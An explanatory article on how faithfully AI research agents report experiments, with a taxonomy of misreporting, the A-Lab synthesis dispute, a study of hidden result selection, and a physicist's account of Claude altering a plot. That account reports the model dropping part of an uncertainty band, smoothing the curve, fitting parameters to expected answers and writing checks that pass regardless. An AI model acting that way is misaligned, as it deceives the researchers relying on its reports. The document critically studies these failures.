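# How faithfully AI research tools report their experiments

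## What an experimental report must state, and how AI tools write one

A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments, through code or laboratory instruments, and writes up the results. Current agents run on large language models, programs that generate text and code. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as a research agent if it, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of research. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes much more autonomous systems that review literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and analyse the data. Some of their papers have passed peer review.

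Each project leaves a write-up, which is the paper readers see, and a record, which is the code, configuration, logs and result files behind it. A write-up is faithful when its statements agree with the record. Faithfulness is a narrower standard than good science, since an agent can accurately describe a badly designed experiment. Faithfulness matters because the write-up is often all that anyone reads. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, point out that a human analyst can answer questions about a report, whereas readers of an agent's report often never open the code or the logs.

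### From an idea to a manuscript

*AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the field, divides research into idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, tables and figures, and writing. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, goes through all of these stages. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to show what each stage passes to the next.

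The process starts with a language model that proposes hypotheses, searches a literature database, drops ideas too close to published work and drafts an experimental plan. A model then turns the plan into a script. The report can first become inaccurate at this step, because a methods section based on the plan will be wrong wherever the script does something else. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of research agents into 45 patterns, one of which is code that diverges from the claimed method.

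The system then runs the script. If the script crashes, the system stores the error and marks the attempt as "buggy". If it finishes, the measurements go into numerical files. Attempts form a tree, in which each new script repairs or modifies an earlier one, and a language model chooses which branches to extend, based partly on their scores and how their plots look. The search has four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising attempt as the starting point for the next. This is a sensible way to search, but the result in the paper has been selected through many comparisons, and a reader cannot tell how many from the result alone.

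The system can also repeat an experiment with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and plot the mean and standard deviation. These repeats can show whether a result was due to a lucky seed, but not how many other configurations the agent tried.

Another script reads the saved files and plots the figures. A model that can interpret images checks the plots for missing legends, unclear labels and misleading displays. Inspecting the image alone will not show whether a curve matches the numbers in the file.

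In the version of The AI Scientist that starts from human-written code, the model keeps notes on each experiment in the style of a laboratory journal, and later writes the results section from that journal and the figures. The text is therefore based on a summary of the results, not directly on the result files. Ding and colleagues see a general risk when agents condense their stored notes, because a summary can drop a qualifying condition and "a hedged finding can quietly become an unhedged one".

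Revision can move the text even further from the experiment logs. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which two agents discuss the results until they agree on an interpretation that could contribute to "a compelling academic paper". A writing module edits the draft while an automated reviewer scores it by a machine-learning conference's guidelines, on points such as originality, clarity and significance. Edits can raise the draft's scores on all of these points without making it match the logs more closely.

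AI research tools differ in how much of the experimental record is available at the writing stage. *Camyla* (2026) describes a system for medical image segmentation (outlining structures in scans) that writes from the proposal, numerical results, ablation results and code of the best configuration. It draws its result charts directly from the numerical data. *FARS* (2026) keeps all stages in one shared workspace and can write up a failed hypothesis as a negative-result paper. Other agents pair a model with a general coding tool, and the model does everything in one long session. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 such sessions. The median session had 185 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) and the longest had 2,816, so a paper has to leave most of them out.

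### What has to stay in

A reader needs to know the operating conditions under which the agent obtained a result, such as the temperature and pressure for a reaction, or the dataset and training length for a model. If the result depends on a threshold for what counts as a detection or a success, the write-up should state its value and whether the agent set it before seeing the data.

The report should also give the number of runs and the rule for choosing which ones to report. If ten runs of the same method differ only by chance and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best score is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Reported alone, it looks like an improvement. Excluding data points or unfinished runs can mislead in the same way, so the report should list each exclusion and the reason for it.

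A report must give the size of each uncertainty and say which measure it is, such as the standard deviation or the standard error of the mean. Over 25 independent runs, the standard error is one fifth of the standard deviation, so a reader who mistakes one for the other on an unlabelled error bar misjudges the scatter by a factor of five. The report should also state each figure's data source and any processing done to produce the figure, such as averaging, interpolation or redrawing a curve.

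A report can leave much of the finer detail to the record, if the record is good enough. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that commits its plans to version control before running the experiments that use them, marks whether each claim is exploratory, and supplies a single entry point that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures without calling an AI model. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) requires the record to include selection decisions and human interventions too, and to link each claim to its evidence. A number's provenance is the link back to the run that produced it. Ding and colleagues have turned requirements like these into a checklist for reviewers.

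### Kinds of misreporting

Omission means leaving out a condition or result that a reader needs to interpret the claim. Selective reporting means doing several analyses or runs and reporting the favourable ones without disclosing the rest. Fabrication means reporting a result that no experiment produced. Misattribution means reporting a real number from the record as the result of a different experiment, metric or run.

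Alfaqeeh and colleagues separate fabrication from misattribution because they need different checks. Searching the result files for a reported value will usually expose a fabricated one. A misattributed value is in the files by definition, so the search won't catch it, and the checker has to find out which run it came from.

Some of these categories overlap. Selective reporting is arguably a special case of omission, since it leaves out the alternatives that did worse. Two other habits can fall under more than one category: plot smoothing, which replaces measured or computed points with a smoother curve, and claim smoothing, which states a source's finding more simply or broadly than the source supports. Published taxonomies are longer (Siow and colleagues have 14 types) because they also count faults in the research itself, such as tuning a method on the data reserved for testing it.

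The three examples that follow are invented.

An agent's log shows that a catalyst converts 92% of the starting material at 350 °C and 41% at 250 °C. The abstract gives the 92% but no temperature. Nothing in the abstract is false, but an engineer whose reactor runs at 250 °C would expect more than twice the conversion she will get. This is omission, and adding "at 350 °C" repairs it. If the abstract also claimed good performance across the whole temperature range, leaving out the 41% would be selective reporting.

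**A detector with the wrong threshold.** A detector scores 1,000 cases, 100 positive and 900 negative, and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of positives that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Threshold | Positives found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 18 | 70/100 = 70% | 70/88 ≈ 80% |
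| 0.3 | 90 | 90 | 90/100 = 90% | 90/180 = 50% |

The paper gives 90% recall "at 0.5". This is misattribution, because the agent did measure 90%, but in the run at 0.3. The error is more misleading if the paper also gives the correct precision for 0.5, since a reader would then think the detector finds 90 positives with only about 23 false alarms. Neither setting achieves this. At 0.3 the detector finds 90 positives but raises 90 false alarms, and at 0.5 it misses 30 positives instead of 10.

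Smoothing can shrink a spike in the data. If an instrument records 2, 2, 12, 2, 2, and the readings on either side are also 2, a five-point moving average replaces each value with the mean of the five values centered on it. Each of the five windows that contain the spike averages (2 + 2 + 12 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 4, so the plot shows a plateau five points wide and 2 above the background instead of a single peak 10 above it. Averaging is a legitimate way to bring out a slow trend, and a caption that gives the window lets the reader allow for it. Without that caption, the figure omits a processing step, and a caption that presents the curve as the raw measurements is wrong.

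### Inaccurate and dishonest reports

Anyone with the record can establish that the detector paper is inaccurate. The configuration file for the run with 90% recall contains 0.3, but the paper has 0.5. The checker does not need to know whether the mismatch came from a mistyped digit, a misread table or a deliberate swap. Fei and colleagues found that the evidence against most unfaithful claims was already in the agent's run directory.

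Calling the report dishonest requires evidence about what the system represented as true or was trying to do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty in language models, defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. It defines inaccuracy as holding a false belief, so a model can say something false without lying. Whether language models believe anything in the human sense is contested, so the paper uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise. The test covers explicit falsehoods but not the withholding of true information, so it would not flag the catalyst abstract, in which every statement is true.

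American rules for federally funded health research make a similar distinction for people. The regulation, explained in the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025), defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. A finding of misconduct also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* gives the new definition of recklessness as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". A legal summary on Mondaq gives the definition of "knowingly" as acting with awareness of the act.

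To judge intent, the Office of Research Integrity suggests, among other things, that investigators look for a pattern of errors and ask whether most of them shifted the data towards the hypothesis. That test probably works less well on a research agent, because a search that keeps the best-scoring attempt at every stage will tend to produce flattering mistakes even if nothing in the system represents a reader who might be misled. A log entry in which the agent notes 70% recall at 0.5, shortly before it writes 90%, would be better evidence, though how much even that proves about intent is disputed.

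### What automation changes

Human scientists tidy their papers too. Tregoning (2026), in *Is the scientific paper still a fraud?*, recalls a 1963 radio talk in which the immunologist Peter Medawar called the scientific paper a fraud because its format presents research as an orderly progression from problem to conclusion. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) similarly criticizes papers for leaving out failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and abandoned approaches. Errors are also common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 p-values, a standard measure of statistical significance, in psychology papers written long before research agents existed. About half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. So a discrepancy in an agent's paper does not by itself show that agents are worse than people.

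An agent can run dozens of variants overnight, so whoever writes the paper has far more results to choose from than if a person had run the experiments. A reader who assumes only as many attempts as a person would make will trust the best result too much. There may also be no author who remembers the failed runs and can describe them if asked.

On the other hand, an agent's session files contain most of its failures, configuration choices and changes of plan as text, many of which a human laboratory would have lost. This makes it easier to prove that a report departs from the record than it was with human researchers, provided that someone keeps the files and hands them over, which often doesn't happen. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

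## A physics paper whose uncertainty band was altered

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, through a calculation in theoretical particle physics. Anthropic published his account, *Vibe physics*, as a guest essay on its site in March 2026, and some of the project's files are public. Schwartz (2026) reports that the project ended in a paper he is proud of, but that along the way the model dropped part of the uncertainty band on the main plot and adjusted the curve to make it look better.

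Under the project's rules, Schwartz could steer Claude only with text prompts, through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit files and run programs. He could not edit files himself or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work by two other models, GPT and Gemini, if he had also obtained it with text prompts. The plan had 102 tasks, and Claude kept a file of notes on each. One, Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, reviews an earlier paper by Schwartz and two colleagues on related quantities. The project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time.

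He chose a problem of the kind he gives second-year graduate students, and he was confident he could solve it himself. Most users of a research agent could not check its work as closely as he could.

### What the band was meant to show

The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision. It is 0 for two back-to-back jets and 1 for a perfectly even spray. With three particles it can be at most 3/4, so higher values require at least four.

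Physicists calculate how often each value of the C-parameter occurs as a series of corrections, and the series breaks down just above 3/4. *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), a draft dated 22 December, names Claude as second author. It lists a second-order coefficient of 124 slightly below 3/4 and 538 slightly above it. The spike is an artefact of stopping the series early. The project aimed to remove it by resummation, adding up the largest terms from every order of the series.

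The resummed formula contains three energy scales that the physicist has to choose. The hard scale is that of the collision, the jet scale that of the narrow sprays of particles, and the soft scale that of the low-energy radiation. The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), gives standard choices for all three. For a collision at 91.2 GeV and a C-parameter of 0.765, they are about 91, 18 and 3.6 GeV.

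The prediction depends on these choices only because the series is truncated. Physicists therefore vary the scales, typically by halving and doubling them, and see how far the prediction moves. They also vary the "profile", which controls where the resummation switches off. The shaded band around the curve shows how far the prediction moves under these variations, which gives a rough idea of how much the missing terms could matter. The band is not a statistical error bar, because it doesn't come from repeated measurements.

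### What the model changed

Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that included hard, jet and soft variations. Claude dropped the hard variations because they were too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz does not say how Claude adjusted it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that varying the hard, jet and soft scales moves a prediction by 8%, 4% and 3%, and that these combine in quadrature (as the square root of the sum of their squares). The full band is √(64 + 16 + 9) ≈ 9.4%, but without the hard variation it is √(16 + 9) = 5%. A measurement 7% away from the prediction would lie inside the full band but outside the reduced one, so a reader who saw only the reduced band might conclude that the theory had failed. Schwartz's papers instead use an envelope, which runs from the lowest to the highest prediction over all the variations. If each scale varied alone,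 the envelope in this example would shrink from 8% to 4% without the hard variation.

The December draft has a band of this kind. Schwartz seems to place the altered plot a few days later, so it may not be the same figure, but the treatment of the hard scale fits his description. In one section, Claude wrote that the uncertainty estimate includes halving and doubling the hard scale. About 15 pages later, it wrote that the hard scale stays fixed in the resummed part because varying it moved the result by about 70%, which it called unphysically large. It also gave the technical reason that at this level of accuracy the formula lacks a piece needed to cancel the effect. A careful reader of the draft could therefore have found the omission, but also the earlier statement that contradicts it.

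The 70% deserved more attention than it got, because it meant that either the prediction was much less certain than the band suggested or there was an error in the formula or the code. In the finished paper, Schwartz varies the hard scale by a factor of two in each direction, together with the profile settings, over a grid that works out at 495 combinations. He takes the envelope of the "valid" ones, presumably those that keep the three scales in the right order, and gets about ±15–20%. This suggests that the 70% came from a mistake Claude had not yet found, although Schwartz does not make that connection.

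The draft also gives ±15–20%, so nobody could have identified the unsound band by its width. Schwartz says the final plot looks similar to the faked one.

Smoothing the curve can also hide a fault, because a kink may be the only visible sign that two parts of a calculation do not join. Schwartz handles this better in the finished paper by stating that the curve still has a small jump at 3/4, well within the uncertainty band. However, the caption of the main figure still describes a smooth crossing.

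### How he found it, and what else was wrong

After three days, Claude had a complete first draft of 20 pages, which had plots and references and looked professional. When Schwartz read it, he found formulas that did not match Claude's own notes. He questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude replied that it had been "masking the problem". He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the underlying error.

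After a couple of days, asking Claude to check again stopped helping because it no longer reported any errors. Schwartz then had it make the plot with the band. He does not say exactly how he discovered the alteration, only that the plots were "too good". He calls the alteration faking and cheating. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which every later result depended. The formula splits the prediction into separate pieces for the collision, the jets and the soft radiation. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Claude wrote in the draft that the jet pieces were identical to those in the earlier paper by Schwartz and his colleagues, but the finished paper has new ones, which fits this account.

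A consistency check should have caught this. The scale dependence of the pieces has to cancel when they are combined, so the other pieces determine a certain number in the soft piece. In the draft's abstract, Claude reported that a direct calculation of this number agreed with the prediction. The finished paper also reports agreement, but for a different number. With the constants used in the draft, the value was about 31 in December and is about 12.5 in the finished paper. Changes of convention may explain some of the gap, but correcting the jet pieces should not have changed a direct calculation of the soft piece, which does not use them. Most likely Claude had worked towards the expected answer in December. That would match Schwartz's complaint that it produced plausible justifications for results it had not derived.

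He also reports that when Claude was asked to verify that the formulas reduced to known results, it wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In another of his examples, Claude asserted that soft radiation raises the C-parameter in proportion to its energy. When told to start from scratch, it found a quadratic dependence on momentum out of the plane of the event. In later code, it replaced the resummed result with the known result multiplied by a suppression factor. Setting that factor to 1 returns the known result, so the code would pass a comparison with that result whether or not the physics was right.

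The draft also contains numbers that are not results. One table sets the spiky second-order values beside a column of "expected" values for the corrected curve. The caption calls the expected values illustrative, but the nearby text lists what the "detailed comparison shows". Another table, labelled schematic, gives an uncertainty of ±25% at a point where the main text gives ±15–20%.

### The checks he imposed

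Before each new section of the paper, Schwartz made Claude go through its task files one at a time and confirm that the draft included every result. These checks revealed many of the mismatched formulas.

He also guided it through the standard cross-checks in his field, such as whether the prediction stays the same when an arbitrary scale changes, and whether it reduces to the ordinary series when the resummation is off. Each check exposed bugs. The finished paper includes a check of the second kind, in which Schwartz brings the three scales together step by step and shows the resummed curve approaching the known one. The caption discloses that the last curve departs slightly from the stated method, using a setting of 0.01 instead of 0 for numerical stability.

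Next, Claude wrote out all the calculations in much more detail than the paper needed, and GPT and Gemini checked them. The models caught one another's mistakes, and GPT solved an integral that Claude had been stuck on. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he still found a few cases where all three had missed terms. None of the models could explain a stray log(4π), which came from a standard subtraction procedure.

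Claude tended to stop looking once it had found one error, so he also repeated "check again" until it found nothing new. In Claude's file of standing instructions, he banned using phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency" to skip steps, and told it to show the calculation or say "I don't know". He writes that such instructions helped a little, but not enough.

Getting the results right took about a week, and the paper came out in early January 2026. Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server does not allow it, on the grounds that a language model cannot take responsibility. The paper lists him as sole author and Claude as "AI research assistant", and its abstract says that Claude did all the calculations, the numerical analysis and the manuscript under a physicist's supervision. Schwartz accepts full responsibility for the content. He says that other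 physicists are using the result and that a follow-up project is comparing it with experimental data.

### Is this what a student would do?

Schwartz puts Claude at the level of a second-year graduate student. The need for checking did not surprise him much, because he would have had to check everything in a student's first project too. But he says a student "would never have handed me a complete draft after three days" and called it perfect. Claude did each cross-check in about five minutes, while a student who did not know how to do one might have needed two weeks. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken one to two years with a student, or three to five months if he had worked alone.

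The speed was also a drawback, because Claude delivered 20 finished-looking pages before Schwartz had properly read any of them. A student's slower progress gives a supervisor many chances to ask where a number came from.

Physicists who responded to the essay mostly discussed issues other than the altered band. Natelson (2026), in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics*, noted that Schwartz is "not exactly unbiased", since he ends an essay on Anthropic's site by recommending a paid subscription. Natelson also worried about who will train the next experts. Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former particle theorist, raises a similar concern on the blog that carries *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*. He argues that an AI that needs supervising like a student is not very useful, because the main purpose of a student project is to train the student.

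An anonymous commenter on Natelson's blog asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked. It's a fair question, especially since Schwartz criticizes automated systems that run hundreds of trials and present the best. He does not say whether he tried other problems, though he says that every leading model failed when he asked for the whole paper in a single prompt.

Given where the essay was published, readers should be more cautious about its praise than about its criticism. Anthropic benefits when a Harvard professor says its model sped up his research tenfold, but has no obvious benefit from his saying that it faked a plot. Schwartz also had little reason to invent the faults, because he is enthusiastic about language models. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that he told a physics conference they will surpass human intelligence within five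 years.

His account is good evidence that a capable model, given explicit instructions for an uncertainty band, can leave out part of the band and still produce a convincing figure. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because it covers one model on one long project. His prompting may also have contributed, since he found that Claude would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want if he kept pressing. Outsiders can compare the draft with the finished paper, but they would need the plotting code and that day's session log to see the alteration itself.

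### Studies of misleading charts

Most experiments on charts and language models address other failures. *ChartAttack* (2026) tests models deliberately prompted to make misleading charts, whereas Schwartz had asked for an honest one. The paper pairs correct bar and line charts with misleading versions made with 11 known distortion techniques, and measures how the change affects answers to questions about the chart.

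*The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) tested models on 1,600 original and misleading charts. Across more than 16,000 responses, even advanced models often misinterpreted the misleading charts when they had no warning. This is a reason for caution about research agents that use a model to inspect their own figures, as The AI Scientist does, although newer models may do better.

The charts in both studies mislead through how they display their data, but the axes and labels on Schwartz's plot were fine. A model that read the plot perfectly would have reported a smooth curve with a reasonable uncertainty band. If Claude had saved the altered values, comparing the figure with the data file would not have revealed the problem either. Someone had to read the code that computed the band, or rerun the calculation with the hard scale varied, to discover that part of the band was missing.

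## An automated materials laboratory and its count of successes

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed this, and the team later corrected the figure to 36 of 57 and changed "novel" in the paper's title to "inorganic".

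The A-Lab is older than most of today's research agents, and people wrote its paper. The lab automated the choice of recipes, the measurements and their first interpretation. The paper's errors are therefore human errors, though some began with a program's incorrect analysis of an X-ray pattern.

### How the laboratory works

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The team looked for compounds that were calculated to be stable or nearly stable and had no entry in the ICSD, the standard database of known inorganic crystals. It dropped those that were likely to react with air or whose starting powders were hard to get.

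For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and a second model proposes a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace for four hours, grind the cooled product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer.

A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, which gives a pattern of peaks. The product may contain several crystalline substances, called phases, whose peaks overlap. A neural network compares the measured pattern with simulated ones and identifies the phases probably present in the product. The simulated pattern for the target is based on its computed structure. Another program then performs Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The refinement also gives the share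 of each phase by weight.

The A-Lab stops working on a target once it makes up more than 50% of the product. Otherwise an algorithm proposes new recipes until one succeeds or none are left. For the iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes gave glassy samples with little of the target. A later one reached 75%, and the search ended. A misread pattern that falsely put the target above 50% would also end the search, leaving any remaining recipes untried.

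According to the corrected paper's supplement, the team trained the refinement program on only eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab's targets together contained 33 elements. The training also rewarded the program for reducing the mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns, which it can sometimes do with the wrong phases.

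### One pattern, two compounds

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through 43 claimed successes, the original 41 and two that people had completed by hand. They concluded that none of the materials was new. In 36 of the 43, the A-Lab's own analysis had put the target above half of the product, and the critics found at least one error in 35 of these:

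- In 18 cases the fit was very poor, often missing strong peaks.
- In 24 cases the paper claimed an ordered structure without evidence of the order, although a disordered version was already known.
- In 8 cases the structure used for the fit was not the predicted one.
- In 3 cases the compound was already in the ICSD.

Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two or more elements share the same positions at random. The Materials Project lists only ordered structures, because standard calculations can't model a position as half one element and half another.

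One disputed compound is an oxide of lead, tin and antimony, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. The predicted crystal has tin and antimony in separate positions. In 1986, chemists reported a compound with the same proportions in which the two elements share positions. Atoms with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays with similar strength, and tin has 50 electrons to antimony's 51, so the two arrangements give almost identical X-ray patterns. The predicted crystal should produce some extra peaks, but they are very weak.

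The A-Lab paper fitted the measured pattern with the ordered structure and counted the synthesis as a success. Leeman and colleagues fitted the same pattern with the 1986 compound and some tin dioxide. On their reading, the A-Lab had remade a relative of Naples yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. The pattern does not rule out the ordered crystal, but they argue that nobody should infer a new material when known ones explain the data. That is a sensible default, particularly for a system that makes dozens of such inferences without a chemist checking each one.

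A diffraction pattern can sometimes show whether a compound is ordered. An ordered crystal of Mg₃NiO₄ would produce a peak near 21°, and the measured pattern has none there. The structure file published with the paper also describes a disordered crystal, although the paper reported the ordered compound.

The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots, without the diffractometer's parameters. They do not call their own fits definitive, and for many of the phosphates they only matched peaks to known compounds without a full refinement.

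### What counts as made

The team used the paper's 50% rule to decide when to stop experimenting, but not to produce the headline count of 41 successes. In seven of those, the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues call even the 50% rule unusual in solid-state chemistry, where researchers normally aim for a nearly pure sample, partly because a chemical analysis of a mixture gives only its average composition.

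The same experiments support very different totals:

| What counts as a success | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target present, as first published | 41 of 58 | 71% |
| Target more than half of the product, by the A-Lab's analysis | 34 of 58 | 59% |
| Target present, including two compounds completed by hand | 43 of 58 | 74% |
| The same, without three targets whose predicted stability is suspect | 43 of 55 | 78% |
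| Target present, after the team's manual re-analysis | 36 of 57 | 63% |
| Predicted compound correctly made, according to Leeman and colleagues | 3 of 58 | 5% |
| The same, and never reported before | 0 of 58 | 0% |

The critics mistakenly credit the 78% to human intervention. Work by hand raised the rate only to 74%, and the rest of the increase came from removing three targets from the total. Their 5% also includes Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, one of the two compounds completed by hand, so by their standard the robots made two compounds on their own.

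Ba₂ZrSnO₆, an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin, shows how much the threshold matters. The A-Lab's analysis put the target above 50% of the product, but its fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks with four known phases. They found that the product was 21% a disordered compound with the target's composition, 44% another known oxide, and 35% unreacted starting powder. If they are right, and the disordered compound counts as the target, then the target was present but made up well under half of the product.

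### What counts as new

The original paper said that all 58 targets were new to the A-Lab, meaning they were absent from the data used to propose recipes. It also said that, to the team's knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of them. The second claim has not held up, because the corrected supplement lists an earlier report of the same or a related material for 44 of the 57 remaining targets.

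Going by the supplement's list, the A-Lab team reported making 38 of the 44 targets that had appeared in earlier reports, but only 4 of the 13 that had not. (These totals include the two compounds completed by hand and four that the team now considers inconclusive.) The team may have searched harder for precedents to its successes, since the critics had already suggested many. Still, the A-Lab's record looks much weaker on compounds that nobody had made before. Leeman and colleagues had also objected to the evidence for all four apparent successes in that group. They considered three of the fits too poor to show anything, and thought the fourth compound's pattern could not be distinguished from that of a known nickel phosphate.

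The count of new compounds also depends on the date used to judge novelty. The critics found the evidence for CaFe₂P₂O₉ convincing but did not count it as new, because others had reported it by the time the A-Lab paper appeared. According to the supplement, that report described a natural mineral and came out after the team had submitted its manuscript. If novelty were judged at submission, the A-Lab would have one convincing new compound instead of none.

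### The correction

Leeman and colleagues relay an early reply from the A-Lab group. The group conceded that its system did not meet human standards, but maintained that the system could quickly prove that a substance can be made, leaving chemists to improve the synthesis.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied formally in an *Author Correction* (2026), writing that they had meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". This explains the title but not the claim about 52 targets, which was explicitly about earlier synthesis reports.

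The team also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The team removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes. It confirmed 36 of these and found that X-ray diffraction alone was not enough to confirm the other four. (The 36 compounds in the critics' table are a different set, which includes the two completed by hand.) The team reports that it could fit each confirmed compound's pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, and that many samples contain prominent by-products.

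This answers much of the objection about poor fits but not the objection about order, because the corrected paper explicitly counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success. Both sides could now agree that the tin–antimony sample contains the 1986 compound and still disagree about whether it is a success. The team counts disordered versions because databases list ordered structures even for materials that form with some disorder. The critics reply that disorder changes magnetic, catalytic and electrical properties, so a chemist who wants the predicted material may get one that behaves differently.

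The corrected count is good evidence that the A-Lab can often make some of a compound with roughly the intended composition and structure, but weak evidence that the predicted ordered crystals exist. The old claim that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds still appears in a one-sentence summary on the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper.

### Temperatures, timings and failed runs

Some of these disputes depend on instrument settings. The predicted form of MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ differs from a known disordered one mainly by a peak at 9.3°. The paper gives the A-Lab's scan range as 10° to 100°, so readers can tell that the scan did not cover this peak.

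The paper describes the heating conditions less completely. It gives the heating rates and the four-hour hold, but for cooling it reports only that the samples cooled naturally to 100 °C. Cooling speed can affect whether atoms become ordered, and according to the supplement, the chemists who first made several of the related lead compounds had cooled them rapidly from a high temperature. A measured cooling curve would have helped in a dispute about whether the atoms were ordered.

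The main text also merges two procedures. It states that the team obtained two more targets by regrinding A-Lab products and heating them to higher temperatures. According to the supplement, each compound had only one of these treatments. The team repeated the Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂ synthesis at 1,100 °C instead of 1,000 °C, and it reground the Mg₃NiO₄ sample and reheated it at the original temperature.

The supplement gives two different heating schedules for CaCr₂P₂O₉, a phosphate the lab failed to make. A note describes four hours at 900 °C, while a figure caption adds six hours at 300 °C beforehand. The difference matters because the team blames the failure on phosphate evaporating, and time at a low temperature gives the phosphate a chance to react before it evaporates.

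Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, so most of the experimental record is failures. The supplement describes every attempt to make one failed compound, BaGdCrFeO₆. For the 11 targets that failed because of slow reactions, it gives one recipe each and omits the others "for the sake of conciseness". That is reasonable in a document for readers, but another laboratory would need the full list to avoid repeating the failures.

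Equipment trouble appears only as averages. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of operations ran into an exception, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, and broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples. An exception during a task pauses it until a person intervenes. The averages do not show which of the 353 runs had such a pause, or how long it lasted. A timestamped furnace log for each sample would let a reader check whether a four-hour hold lasted four hours.

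## Two AI scientist systems tested for hidden selection

The A-Lab researchers disclosed that most of their recipes had failed, but a paper by a research agent may report one good result without giving the number of attempts. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems for choices that affect the reported result but may not appear in the paper. The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, released the study in September 2025 and revised it that December.

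The researchers tested two systems, both released in the first half of 2025. In Agent Laboratory, agents discuss the results before writing them up. The AI Scientist v2 is the version of Sakana's system that searches a tree of experiments and does not need human-written code to start from. The researchers kept the default language models, except that they used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code in The AI Scientist v2 because the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was no longer supported.

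The researchers looked for four faults: choosing easy datasets, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the more flattering metric, and selecting results by their test scores.

### A puzzle the models had not seen

An agent may do well on a public dataset because its language model was trained on the answers. An agent may also choose a dataset because it is popular, and this is hard to distinguish from choosing it because it is easy. The researchers therefore invented a task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, and generated all the data themselves.

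Each item in the task is a row of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colors. A hidden rule determines whether the row's correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The research agent must write a program that learns to predict the labels from examples.

As is usual in machine learning, the program learns from a training set, the researcher compares versions and settings on a validation set, and a test set is for one final measurement. Because Luo and colleagues made the data, they could change one factor at a time, such as the number of wrong labels or the order of a list, and see whether the agent's behavior changed.

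### Which datasets the systems picked

For the first experiment, the researchers made 20 datasets. Each was harder than the one before in exactly one way, with either a more complex rule, more distinct symbols or longer rows. They gave the datasets random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The agent had to choose four datasets after seeing only their names and a supposed best previous score for each, which was higher for the easier ones.

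The researchers only needed to see the choice, so they did not run the experiments that would have followed. This made it practical to run each system 1,000 times with the previous scores and 1,000 times without them.

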